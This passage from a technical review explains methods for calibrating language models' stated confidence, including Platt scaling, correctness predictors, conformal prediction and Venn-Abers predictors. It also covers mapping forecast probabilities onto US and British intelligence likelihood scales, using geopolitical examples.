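These maps were in use before language models stated their confidence in words. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found temperature scaling surprisingly effective, often better than other methods, but applied it to the scores a network gives to every possible answer. With four options, a high temperature can lower the top answer's probability toward 25%, but it can lower a single stated probability only toward 50%, because the map has no scores for the other options. Many closed models no longer provide the token probabilities that would supply those scores, so an analyst has to reconstruct log-odds from a rounded percentage.

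Language models round their stated confidence heavily. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for their confidence on knowledge, mathematics and misconception questions. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 available numbers, and its three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 in 68% of cases and was right in 79% of those. A recalibration map can change that 100% to 79%, but more than two thirds of the answers will then have the same probability, and no map can separate the correct ones from the incorrect ones.

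Changing the question may help more. When Dai and Wang asked for a number from 0 to 20 instead, stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better for every model, though the gains were modest. On their measure of efficiency, where 1 means confidence captures all the available information, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0.74 to 0.79 and GPT-5.2 from 0.92 to 0.95. When asked for a number between 3 and 38, the models still chose multiples of five more than half the time, and Qwen3 30B gave a number clearly outside the range in 21% of its responses.

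Answers of 0% or 100% cause a separate problem, because their log-odds are infinite. With a positive slope, Platt scaling leaves a stated 100% at 100%, however often the model is wrong. The usual remedy is to replace 100% with a slightly lower number first, but the corrected probability depends on the number chosen. With a slope of 0.5, 99% becomes 91%, while 99.9% becomes 97%. Refitting the slope would partly make up for the difference. Histogram binning and isotonic regression avoid the problem because they don't use log-odds.

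Another option is to apply Platt scaling to the raw percentage, which is always finite. But as *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) points out, this version can't leave its input unchanged, so it distorts probabilities already well calibrated.

### Learning from a model's whole record

A recalibration map applies the same correction to every answer stated at 90%. A correctness predictor instead takes the question and the answer as input, so it can learn, for example, that a model's history answers are more reliable than its chemistry answers. It can therefore improve discrimination, meaning how well the probabilities separate correct answers from incorrect ones, as well as calibration.

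Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Qwen3-8B to predict whether an answer is right, using about 10,000 answers that each of eight models gave to questions from the MMLU exam. Each training example contained the question, the name of the model that answered, its full response, and whether it was right. On new answers from Gemma 3 27B, the predictor had an AUROC of 0.865 and an ECE of 0.029. Qwen3-8B without this training, asked to state the probability that the same answers were right, had an AUROC of 0.738 and an ECE of 0.160. A predictor trained only on Gemma's examples had an AUROC of 0.811, so including the other models' examples helped.

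Models had no special advantage in predicting their own success, as Moran's results and the probe experiments also suggested. When Xiao and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict from the question alone whether Llama would answer correctly, the two did about equally well.

Hayes and colleagues trained Pinocchio on 32,419 answers from seven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Its expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.107 was much worse than that of recalibrated stated confidence, but its Brier score was much better because it separated right answers from wrong ones far better. It still had an AUROC of 0.804 on answers from GPT-6 Astra, which was released after Pinocchio was trained.

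Recalibration remains useful for correctness predictors because their ranking of answers often carries over to new material better than their probabilities do. Pinocchio had an ECE of 0.259 on four open models it had not been trained on. With 100 labelled answers, Platt scaling reduced this to 0.076 and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.058. The predictor that Xiao and colleagues trained on MMLU had an ECE of 0.105 on trivia questions, which fell to 0.031 after recalibration with 5% of the trivia data, about 700 answers.

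These predictors need thousands of labelled answers, and their corrections are much harder to audit than two fitted numbers. A less demanding version retrieves the five most similar past examples and puts them in the prompt. This reduced ECE from 0.166 to 0.119 when Qwen3-32B judged Gemma's answers, but it hardly helped with the smaller Qwen3-8B.

Some of a predictor's skill may also apply only to questions with known answers. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, the general predictor's accuracy rose by seven percentage points when it was shown the option a model had chosen as well as the question. They attribute this to the predictor's own knowledge of the subject. That knowledge couldn't determine the answer to the ceasefire question, so the predictor would have to rely more on the type of question and the wording of the forecast.

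## Conformal prediction and its error-rate guarantee

A recalibration map can fit past forecasts closely and still be wrong by an unknown amount on new ones. With conformal prediction, the user chooses a maximum error rate, such as 10%, and the method returns a set of answers that contains the right one at least 90% of the time. The share of sets that contain the right answer is called coverage.

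The guarantee holds with any number of past cases, even if the model's own probabilities are wrong. The main argument for conformal prediction is that no method in the earlier sections offers this. However, the guarantee requires new questions to resemble past ones in a particular way, and world events can break that resemblance.

### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The most common version is called "split" because it keeps the questions used for calibration separate from those used for training. For yes/no forecasts it works as follows:

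1. Collect n past questions with known outcomes, and the probability the model gave for each.
2. Score each forecast as 1 minus the probability the model gave to what actually happened. If the model gave a ceasefire 70%, the score is 0.30 if the ceasefire happened and 0.70 if it did not.
3. Choose an error rate α and calculate k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. The threshold q is the kth smallest score.
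4. For a new question, keep every outcome to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 99 past questions and a 10% error rate, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.62, the method keeps any outcome to which the model assigns a probability of at least 38%.

| Probability of "yes" | Probability of "no" | Set |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | yes |
| 70% | 30% | yes |
| 55% | 45% | yes or no |
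| 20% | 80% | no |

The proof uses the ranks of all 100 scores, including the one the new question will have once its outcome is known. If the new question is like the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the right answer. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) gives the general result that coverage is at least 1 − α and, if no two scores are tied, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

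With very few past questions, k can be larger than n. The threshold is then infinite, as *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) explains, so the set contains every possible answer. Avoiding this requires at least nine past questions for a 10% error rate and at least 99 for a 1% error rate.

The 90% coverage is also an average over all the calibration sets an analyst might have drawn. With a particular set of 99 questions, the long-run coverage could easily be 87% or 93%, because its standard deviation is about three points. This variation seems manageable in practice. *Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles* (2026) reports coverage close to the target on seven datasets with only 100 labelled examples.

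The guarantee holds even for a bad model, but a bad model can make the sets useless. Suppose a model always gives one outcome a 95% probability and is wrong on 15 of the 99 past questions. The 90th smallest score is then 0.95, so the method keeps any outcome with a probability of at least 5%. Every set is therefore "yes or no", which always includes the true outcome but gives the reader no information.

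### Why a set is not a probability

A prediction set does not translate directly into a likelihood word. With the threshold at 0.62, forecasts of 63% and 99% both produce the set "yes", although in Kent's chart the first would be "probable" and the second "almost certain". The set "yes or no" covers forecasts from 38% to 62%, which is close to Kent's "chances about even". That match is a coincidence, because the same set would cover forecasts from 5% to 95% for the overconfident model in the last example.

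At a 10% error rate, a set containing only "yes" can have less than a 90% chance of being right. Sets that contain both answers are always right, so single-answer sets can be wrong more than 10% of the time while overall coverage stays at 90%. If 40% of the sets contain both answers, for example, the single-answer sets are right only 83% of the time. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) measured this on multiple-choice questions with a 90% coverage target. A Qwen model's single-option sets were right 83.8% of the time in English and 70.8% of the time in Arabic.

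The error rate below which an answer enters the set is a p-value, so it can't be used as the probability of that answer. It measures how unusual such a large miss would be if that answer were correct. For the 70% forecast, "no" would have a score of 0.70. If six of the 99 past scores are at least that high, "no" enters once the error rate falls below 7%, which is its p-value. "Yes" would have a score of 0.30, and if 40 past scores are at least that high, its p-value is 41%. The two p-values add up to 48%, but the probabilities of "yes" and "no" must add up to 100%.

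The analyst could instead report the fraction of past "yes" sets that were right. That would be a real probability estimate, but the method amounts to histogram binning with two or three very wide bins.

### Sets of sampled answers

For free-answer questions, the set is usually built from sampled answers. Suppose we ask a model 50 times who will lead State A's government on 1 January. It names the incumbent 30 times, the opposition leader 15 times and the finance minister 5 times. Each name's score is the share of answers that went to names the model gave more often: 0 for the incumbent, 0.6 for the opposition leader and 0.9 for the finance minister. If past questions give a threshold of 0.7, the set contains the incumbent and the opposition leader.

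A threshold can only select from answers the model produced, so coverage cannot exceed the share of questions for which the model produced the right answer at least once. In *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, Azizi (2026) drew 50 answers per question from three small models on six sets of questions, with a 90% coverage target. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Qwen3-8B produced the right answer at least once for 36.7% of questions, and coverage was the same. On easier trivia, both figures were 81.1%. Coverage equalled this limit in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and question set.

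A larger model helped only a little. The samples included the right answer for 61% of all questions with Qwen3-8B and 66% with Qwen3-32B. Adding an "answer not listed" option raised coverage to 92%, but the system used that option on 46% of the questions and was correct in only 57% of those cases.

*MiRD* (2026) separates the two ways a set can fail:

error rate = P(right answer never sampled) + P(right answer sampled but left out)

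Suppose the target error rate is 10%. If a model fails to name the eventual winner in 8% of cases, the threshold can exclude the winner in only another 2%. If the model fails to name the winner in 30% of cases, the target is impossible to meet. This is a serious problem for political forecasts, where the outcomes that matter most may be ones nobody thought to name.

### Removing or weakening claims

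For longer answers, the method can delete doubtful claims until the rest is likely to be entirely correct. Mohri and Hashimoto call this conformal factuality. They had GPT-4 split each answer into claims and scored each claim by how many of five alternative answers also contained it. For each calibration answer, they found the lowest cut-off that left only true claims. They then used the quantile formula to turn those cut-offs into one threshold for new answers.

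This raised the share of GPT-4's biographies with no false claims from about 30% to 80%, while keeping around half of the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, the share of fully correct answers rose from 78% to 93%, with about a quarter of the claims removed. On mathematics problems, it rose from 75% to 95%. Each group had only 50 questions, half of them used for calibration. The measured share of correct answers had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across random splits.

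The guarantee counts an empty answer as correct. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that high factuality targets often left answers empty or with nothing useful in them. Deleting claims also can't add a fact that the original answer lacked.

When an answer contains only one claim, such as a date of birth, deleting that claim means abstaining. Conformal linguistic calibration makes the claim vaguer instead. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, sampled 100 answers per question from a Llama model and grouped them by meaning. Starting with the most common answer, they added the groups closest to it in meaning and had GPT-4o write a claim that covered each enlarged set. They used past questions to determine how many of the 100 answers a claim had to cover to reach the target accuracy.

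Accuracy on new questions stayed within the guaranteed range on both SimpleQA and a set of Google queries. The researchers also trained a model to do the rewriting in one step. As the required confidence rose, this model changed "born on May 8, 1994" to "born in the year 1994", and then to a statement that the birthday was not a common one, which is unlikely to be wrong but is useless to the reader.

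Weakening a forecast changes it more than weakening a claim about the past does. "A and B will sign a ceasefire by 30 June" could become "A and B will hold talks this year", which is more likely to be true but doesn't answer the original question. The original claim with a stated probability of 70% would be more useful to someone who must decide by 30 June.

### Venn-Abers predictors

One branch of conformal prediction returns probabilities. *Venn-Abers predictors* (2012) introduced this approach, which uses isotonic regression to fit a recalibration map that never decreases. The method fits the map twice, once with the new case added as a "yes" and once with it added as a "no", giving two probabilities, p₁ and p₀, that form a range.

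In the earlier 100-answer example, 21 of the 30 answers stated at 90% were right. For a new answer stated at 90%, the two fits give

p₁ = 22/31 = 71.0%

p₀ = 21/31 = 67.7%

The range is narrow because there are 30 past answers at that level. If the record held only three answers, all stated at 90% and two of them right, the range would be 50% to 75%. *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (2024) recommends the Venn-Abers method for small samples because a single isotonic fit can overfit them badly, while the Venn-Abers range shows how much the estimate depends on one more case.

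A user who needs one number can combine the two with a formula given in *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026):

p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁)

The result is 69% for the larger record and 60% for the record with three answers. The formula moves the estimate closer to 50% when the range is wide.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that whichever of the two numbers matches the actual outcome is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell which one that is until the outcome is known. This is weaker than the claim in *Classifier Calibration at Scale* that the range is certain to contain the true probability. A range of 68% to 71% could be well calibrated across all answers stated at 90% and still be far from the true chance of one particular ceasefire.

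*Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering* (2024) applied Venn-Abers predictors to yes/no answers from Llama 2 7B. Of the conformal methods, this one fits probability statements best, because it gives a range of probabilities for each answer. If the range falls within one band of a likelihood scale, an analyst can report it as that band's likelihood word. If it straddles two bands, there is too little calibration data to choose between them.

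### Why world events break the assumption

All of these guarantees depend on exchangeability, the assumption that past and new cases could be shuffled without changing their joint distribution. This assumption is why the new score in the proof was equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. It is reasonable for trivia questions drawn at random from one large collection, but not for world events, because their order matters.

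Suppose all 99 calibration questions date from before a change of government in State A. The model expects the new leaders to behave like the old ones, so its misses become larger, and 25% of new scores now exceed 0.62 instead of 10%. Coverage is then 75%, but the sets look exactly as they did before. Only a run of wrong sets would reveal the problem. (Drift of this kind also affects fitted recalibration maps.)

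Related events, such as those that depend on the same war, cause a different problem because their prediction sets tend to be right or wrong together. An average coverage of 90% over many years could include quiet years with almost no errors and a crisis in which most of the sets fail. And if 40 of the 99 calibration questions concern one war, the threshold largely reflects how well the model predicted events in that war.

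No published study seems to have tested conformal prediction on a language model's geopolitical forecasts. The closest evidence comes from statistical models of armed conflict. In *Conflict Forecasting via Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes*, Basarkar, Kendall and colleagues (2026) classified each month in each country as peace, escalation, war or de-escalation, and forecast the sequence for up to six months from January 2025. Months within a country are not exchangeable, so they used a version of conformal prediction that shuffles whole blocks of a country's history while preserving the number of changes from one category to another.

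Coverage was close to the target for the 86 of 191 countries that the researchers kept. They left out countries whose state had hardly ever changed, because such histories give the method almost nothing to shuffle. Sweden, for example, had 420 months of unbroken peace, yet its six-month set was still full of sequences containing conflict. The method is thus least informative about the event a government would most want to anticipate, a first outbreak of war in a peaceful country.

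Long forecasts were also vague. In simulated data with a 95% target, the six-month sets contained, on average, 50 of the 64 sequences that the definitions of the four states allow.

### Good coverage overall, poor coverage in a crisis

Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee holds only on average across cases. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that coverage can be too high on easy questions and too low on hard ones. An exact guarantee for every case is impossible without strong assumptions.

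Rare events make this worse. Suppose a model gives every country a 10% chance of a coup, and coups happened in 9 of 99 past cases. The 90 cases without a coup have a score of 0.10 and the nine with a coup have a score of 0.90, so the 90th smallest score is 0.10. The method then keeps only outcomes with a probability of at least 90%, so every set contains only "no coup". Coverage is about 90%, but the sets miss every coup.

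Real conflict data gave a similar result. Randahl, Williams and Hegre (2024), in *Bin-Conditional Conformal Prediction of Fatalities from Armed Conflict*, forecast monthly deaths in each country from 2000 to 2022 with a random forest, a machine-learning model. About 87% of the country-months had no deaths. The table shows the share of conformal intervals that contained the actual number of deaths. The target was 90%.

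| | All country-months | No deaths | Some deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard conformal | 92% | 98% | 52% |
| Separate thresholds | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The second row shows results from the researchers' remedy, which compares each possible death toll only with past cases of similar severity. For a yes/no question, this would mean one threshold for events that happened and another for events that didn't. The remedy produces wider intervals and requires enough past cases in each group. An analyst could also set thresholds by region or type of crisis, but few regions have 99 resolved questions about coups.

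These results mostly come from randomly shuffled months, and the shuffling made the data exchangeable. Randahl and colleagues acknowledge that exchangeability is a strong assumption. When they trained on earlier months and tested on later ones, they got similar results, though coverage was slightly low for the most extreme values.

### When the model's settings change

The model can change even when the events stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (October 2026) varied two settings that operators often adjust, the numerical precision of the model's weights and the temperature. For example, halving the temperature changes probabilities of 60% and 40% to 69% and 31%. With the 38% cut-off from the first example, "no" would fall from 40% to 31% and drop out of the set, although the model had learned nothing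 new.

The audit tested eight small models against a target coverage of 90%. The table gives their average coverage when they ran at low precision and a temperature of 0.5, with thresholds calibrated under the same settings or under 11 others.

| | Same settings | Other settings, average | Other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
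| DBpedia-14 (classifying texts) | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |

On MMLU-Pro, a mismatch in settings could raise the error rate from the promised 10% to nearly 50%. The effect varied so much between models and datasets that the researchers could not predict it from the settings alone. Calibrating under every setting and using the largest threshold restored coverage in nearly all cases but made the prediction sets larger. The audit used probabilities computed from the models' outputs, so stated probabilities might be less affected by these settings. But a developer can also replace the model, and a threshold calibrated on the old model has no guarantee for the new one.

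Conformal factuality has the same weakness. Chen and colleagues calibrated it on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from a small Qwen model. Accuracy fell below the target, most of all in mathematics. Accuracy also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding similar false claims to the calibration data raised accuracy again, but many more answers were then empty.

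### Weighted and adaptive versions

One way to restore the guarantee is to give more weight to past questions that resemble the new ones. Each past question's weight is the ratio of how common such questions are now to how common they were in the calibration set. The method sorts the questions by score and adds up their weights, starting from the lowest score. The threshold is the score at which this running total reaches 90% of the total weight. The total includes the weight of the new question, which is given an infinite score because its outcome is unknown.

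An unusual new question can get so much weight that the prediction set contains every answer. With 99 past questions of weight 1 and a new question of weight 12, for example, the new question holds 12/111, or 10.8%, of the total. The past scores hold only 89.2%, which is short of the required 90%, so the threshold is infinite. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, avoid this by replacing the new question's weight with the largest weight among the past ones. They also measure resemblance with text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a question's meaning. On the MMLU exam, their method's coverage was more reliable than the standard method's under shifts between subjects.

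Weighting can correct for a change in the mix of questions, such as more about wars and fewer about elections. It assumes that similar questions still turn out the same way, but a new government or weapon may change that. A more general version lets the analyst choose the weights, for example by favouring recent cases. Its coverage can fall below the target by an amount that depends on how much the world has changed, which nobody can measure until the outcomes are known.

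Adaptive conformal prediction learns from its mistakes instead. In its usual form, it updates the working error rate after each outcome:

new α = old α + γ(target − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the last set was wrong and 0 if it was right, and γ sets the size of the steps. With a 10% target and γ = 0.05, each miss lowers α by 0.045, which widens later sets, and each success raises it by 0.005. One miss balances nine successes, so the long-run error rate moves towards 10% even if the world keeps changing. But the method widens its sets only after a miss, and a January forecast about a ceasefire by 30 June may not produce an update for almost six months.

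For geopolitical questions, a conformal error rate is a target that nobody has verified. An analyst could still use the sets to sort questions, for example by sending a colleague every question whose set contains both "yes" and "no" for review. But printing "90% guaranteed" beside a forecast would be misleading, because the assumption behind the guarantee is most likely to fail in a crisis. Venn-Abers ranges are more useful for stating a probability, though they depend on the same assumption. A convincing test would take a language model's forecasts in date order and report coverage separately for each region and for the events that happened.

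## Restricting answers to a fixed scale of likelihood words

The methods so far produce numbers or sets of answers, but intelligence agencies mostly write their forecasts in words. Many use a likelihood scale, an official list that ties each word to a range of percentages. A developer can require a model to use only the words on such a scale. This adds no information to the model's forecasts, but it lets readers look up the range that a word like "likely" stands for.

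People who work in intelligence already know such scales. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) favours words over numbers because most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data, so a figure like 55% would look too precise. It adds that a scale stops analysts from writing "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which hints at a judgement without making one.

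A closed vocabulary is also easy to check. A program can reject a draft that calls a ceasefire "a serious possibility" and prompt the model for a listed term instead. Once enough outcomes are known, anyone can compare the share of "likely" events that happened with the official range for that word.

### The US and British scales

The US scale appears in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The standards grew out of a 2004 law that drew on inquiries into the 9/11 attacks and Iraq's supposed weapons (Belfer Center, 2024). Later amendments concern training and complaint handling, not the scale.

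The British scale, the Probability Yardstick, began in Defence Intelligence in the early 2000s, according to a UK government news story. The version below dates from March 2025.

| US range | US terms | British range | British terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance, remote | above 0% to about 5% | remote chance |
| 5–20% | very unlikely, highly improbable | about 10% to 20% | highly unlikely |
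| 20–45% | unlikely, improbable | about 25% to 35% | unlikely |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance, roughly even odds | about 40% to just under 50% | realistic possibility |
| 55–80% | likely, probable | about 55% to 75% | likely, probable |
| 80–95% | very likely, highly probable | about 80% to 90% | highly likely |
| 95–99% | almost certain, nearly certain | about 95% to just under 100% | almost certain |

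The US terms come in two sets, one based on "likely" and the other on "probable". The directive strongly discourages mixing the sets, and a product that mixes them must carry a disclaimer.

The US and British scales differ in places. A 42% forecast is "unlikely" on the US scale but a "realistic possibility" on the British one, so a prompt has to name the scale as well as the words. The British scale also gives "possibility" a numerical range, which is useful because a CIA survey of analysts and policy officers found no satisfactory agreement on what "possible" meant.

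### Likelihood and analytic confidence

Both governments separate the probability of an event from analytic confidence, which is an analyst's rating of how well founded the judgement is. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low based on the information they have, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and volatile the subject is. Directive 203 forbids putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

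Two people might each put the chance of a ceasefire at 70%, one with high confidence after reading both governments' cabinet papers and the other with low confidence after reading two newspaper articles. Both forecasts are "likely", but the second could change a lot when new information arrives.

The US rule that analysts state likelihood and confidence separately came from years of confusion, according to a 2019 paper that ODNI later released (National Intelligence University, 2024). The 2007 version of Directive 203 told analysts to state their confidence but didn't define it, and agencies adopted different criteria. Senior readers complained that the confidence statements were confusing. A 2013 instruction therefore told writers of the President's Daily Brief to put likelihood and confidence in separate statements, and the 2015 directive extended the rule to all agencies.

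Even so, the paper says the confusion persisted, partly because the same evidence affects both ratings. It gives the example of analysts calling an invasion "almost certain" while expressing low confidence in that judgement, which it considers nonsensical.

If a model writes "I am confident that A and B will sign a ceasefire", it could mean that a ceasefire is very probable, or that it has good evidence for whatever probability it would give. Research on language models adds to the confusion by using "confidence" for what intelligence agencies call likelihood. In the training by Hager and colleagues, for instance, "medium confidence" meant a probability between 40% and 60%, but a reader of intelligence reports would take the phrase as a comment on the evidence.

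A drafting system can avoid this by asking for a likelihood term in one field and a description of the evidence in another. Only the first can be scored directly against outcomes, because "low confidence" doesn't imply that any particular share of events will happen. But the British guidance says that confidence can also explain how susceptible a judgement is to change, so another possible test is whether low-confidence forecasts later changed more than the others.

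### Putting the definitions in the prompt

The easiest way to impose a scale is to copy it into the prompt and tell the model to use exactly one listed term per forecast. This works with any model, including closed ones. But the model can still use the permitted words with meanings that differ from the scale's, and readers can't tell from the text whether "likely" stood for 60% or 85%.

Some evidence suggests that a fixed list helps on questions with known answers. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, had models answer science questions and questions built around common misconceptions, and state their confidence either as a number or by choosing from 12 phrases. GPT-4o wrote the list and gave each phrase a spread of probabilities. The models were better calibrated with this list than when they made up a spread for each answer, and better calibrated with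 GPT-4o's definitions than with definitions from a survey of people. Official scales may have the same problem as the survey, since their definitions also come from people.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) also favours reading confidence from a model's wording over using its stated numbers or token probabilities. It cautions that well-calibrated confidence estimates don't always pick out errors well.

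### Comparing the probabilities of the phrases

A developer with access to token probabilities can instead calculate how likely the model is to write each listed phrase, then choose the most probable one. This ensures that the answer comes from the list, but the phrases differ in length, which makes their probabilities harder to compare.

The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Suppose a model gives "likely" a probability of 0.20. For "almost no chance", it gives "almost" 0.02, then "no" 0.5, then "chance" 0.98:

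0.02 × 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.0098

Every extra word can only lower the product, so long phrases start at a disadvantage. A common correction takes the geometric mean per token, but here that gives

0.0098^(1/3) = 0.21

which beats the 0.20 for "likely". The system would report "almost no chance" although the model was about 20 times more likely to write "likely". The correction overshoots because the last word of a set phrase is almost automatic once the others are there.

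Giving each term a letter from A to G makes all the options the same length. But models can favour certain positions in a list, as Ding found with multiple-choice questions, so the developer should shuffle the order of the terms several times and average the results.

Common words also have an advantage. "Likely" appears in ordinary text far more often than "highly improbable", whatever the question. One remedy is to divide each phrase's probability by its probability after a neutral question:

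| | After the ceasefire question | After a neutral question | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| likely | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| very likely | 0.12 | 0.04 | 3 |
| remote | 0.0005 | 0.0001 | 5 |

In this invented example, the division moves "very likely" ahead of "likely", as intended, but it also puts "remote" first because of a tiny change. A developer would have to exclude phrases that are improbable after both questions.

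A phrase's probability is also not the probability of the event. If the model gives "likely" 60%, "very likely" 30% and "roughly even chance" 10%, it doesn't think a ceasefire has a 60% chance. Weighting the midpoint of each US range gives a better estimate:

0.6 × 67.5% + 0.3 × 87.5% + 0.1 × 50% = 72%

Another limit is access to token probabilities. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) used only OpenAI models for an analysis that needed these probabilities, and even then only the 20 most probable tokens at each step were available.

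### Looking up the word for a number

In the remaining option, the model states a number, a recalibration map corrects it, and a program looks up the matching term in a table. The model doesn't have to apply the scale itself, and the number remains available for scoring.

Correcting a probability can change the word assigned to it. In the Platt scaling example, the increase from 70% to 81% would change a "likely" ceasefire to a "very likely" one on the US scale, or a "highly likely" one on the British scale. The lookup therefore has to come after the correction. It should also use the unrounded figure, because rounding 79.6% to 80% moves it from inside the US range for "likely" to the edge of that range.

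The US ranges share their boundaries, so 80% is both "likely" and "very likely", and Directive 203 gives no rule for choosing between them. Language models often produce these boundary values because they tend to give probabilities in multiples of five, and all six shared boundaries are multiples of five.

If each range includes its lower end, the scale treats an event and its opposite differently. An 80% chance of a ceasefire would be "very likely", while the 20% chance of no ceasefire would be "unlikely" rather than "very unlikely". Assigning each boundary value to the term nearer 50% avoids this, since 80% becomes "likely" and 20% "unlikely". The developer should choose the rule before seeing any outcomes, or they could pick the one that makes the results look better.

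The British scale has gaps instead, such as the one between 75% and 80%. Its figures are approximate, so a program can round a forecast in a gap to the nearest multiple of five. A forecast of 77% becomes "likely" and one of 78% becomes "highly likely". Rounding doesn't help at 50%, which has no British term. A system could print the number there or pass the question to an analyst, but it shouldn't change the forecast to 49% or 55% to make a term fit.

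Values beyond the ends of a scale need a rule too. A forecast of 0.3% is a "remote chance" on the British scale but falls below the US scale, which starts at 1%. The nearest US term is "almost no chance", and keeping the number beside it distinguishes 0.3% from 5%. Neither scale has a term for 0% or 100%. A model that gives either figure for a future event has probably made an error, so the program should check the answer before looking up a word.

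### Treating each phrase as a spread of probabilities

A lookup table assigns the same word to every probability from 55% to 80%. Scoring that word requires deciding what it stands for, usually a single number such as the midpoint. Wang, Lam and colleagues instead represent the word as a probability distribution. For example, "maybe" could be a beta distribution (a flexible curve between 0 and 100%) that peaks at 50% and falls towards both ends.

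Treating a phrase as a distribution over probabilities changes how expected calibration error (ECE) is calculated. A numerical forecast belongs to one group of similar forecasts, but a phrase adds a fraction of a forecast to every group its distribution covers. If "likely" were spread evenly from 55% to 80%, each "likely" forecast would add a fifth of a forecast to each of the five-point groups in that range. This makes the ECE depend less on where the groups begin and end.

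One correction method replaces some of a model's likelihood phrases with others. It uses past answers to calculate how much the expected calibration error (ECE) would change if, say, "maybe" replaced "likely". It then finds the replacements that reduce the error most, with a penalty for changing the overall mix of phrases too much. The result might be a rule that changes 30% of the model's "likely" answers to "maybe".

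The method was first applied to radiologists, using 2,662 chest X-ray reports and taking the matching CT reports as the truth. For edema (fluid in the lungs), the resulting advice was to write "may" in place of "present" and "likely". A radiologist can follow that advice more easily than a formula for log-odds.

The table below averages their results for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. To compare the methods, they turned each phrase back into the mean of its distribution.

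| | Science: ECE | Brier score | Misconceptions: ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Stated number, Platt scaling | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Phrase from the list | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Phrase, after replacement | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Choosing from a list roughly halved the calibration error without any fitted correction. But when past answers were used to fit a correction, numbers did as well as phrases, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer phrases when a number is available. The replacement method is more useful for human analysts and old reports, where only words are available.

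The method can also give two identical forecasts different words, which is awkward for official use. If 30% of "likely" answers must change and nothing distinguishes them, the method picks which ones to change at random. Wang, Lam and colleagues chose settings that make such splits uncommon.

### What models mean by the words

Without an official definition, models use likelihood words somewhat differently from people. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and ERNIE-4, a model trained mostly on Chinese text, with a survey of 123 people. Of 17 words and phrases, GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11, and GPT-4 and ERNIE-4 on 12 each. GPT-4's median for "likely" differed from the human median by 15 points, though the two agreed on "almost certain" and "about even". Prompting GPT-4 in Chinese instead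 of English changed its median for "highly likely" by 10 points.

They also tested whether GPT-4 could choose a likelihood word to fit data. In one question, it was given 20 measured heights and had to choose whether the next would "almost certainly", "likely" or "maybe" fall below 99, or pick one of two negative options. GPT-4 beat chance on all four measures of consistency but was far from perfect, and asking it to reason step by step clearly helped on only one of them.

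A journal version followed in 2026. In *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (2026), Kejriwal gives the example of a model that uses "likely" for 80% while a reader takes it to mean 65%. On the US scale, 80% is the top of the range for "likely". He also says that changing "he" to "she" in a prompt often made the models' estimates more rigid, whereas the 2024 version found almost no significant difference between "he" and "she" prompts.

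How serious these gaps are depends on the comparison. *A comparison of human and GPT-4 use of probabilistic phrases* (Maloney, Dal Martello and colleagues, 2024) tested 23 phrases in investment and medical advice. According to Belem and colleagues, it found that GPT-4 differed from people about as much as people differed from one another, or less.

In the broadest recent test, *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (August 2026), Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, for the probability behind each of 11 expressions. They compared the answers with averages from 20 human studies. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did, but generally gave them higher probabilities. The gap was largest for "possible", at about 51% for models and 37% for people. The excess seemed about two points greater for negative words such as "unlikely",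 but the evidence for that difference is weak.

If a model's "unlikely" stands for a higher probability than the reader assumes, the reader will underestimate the risk even when the model's estimate is right.

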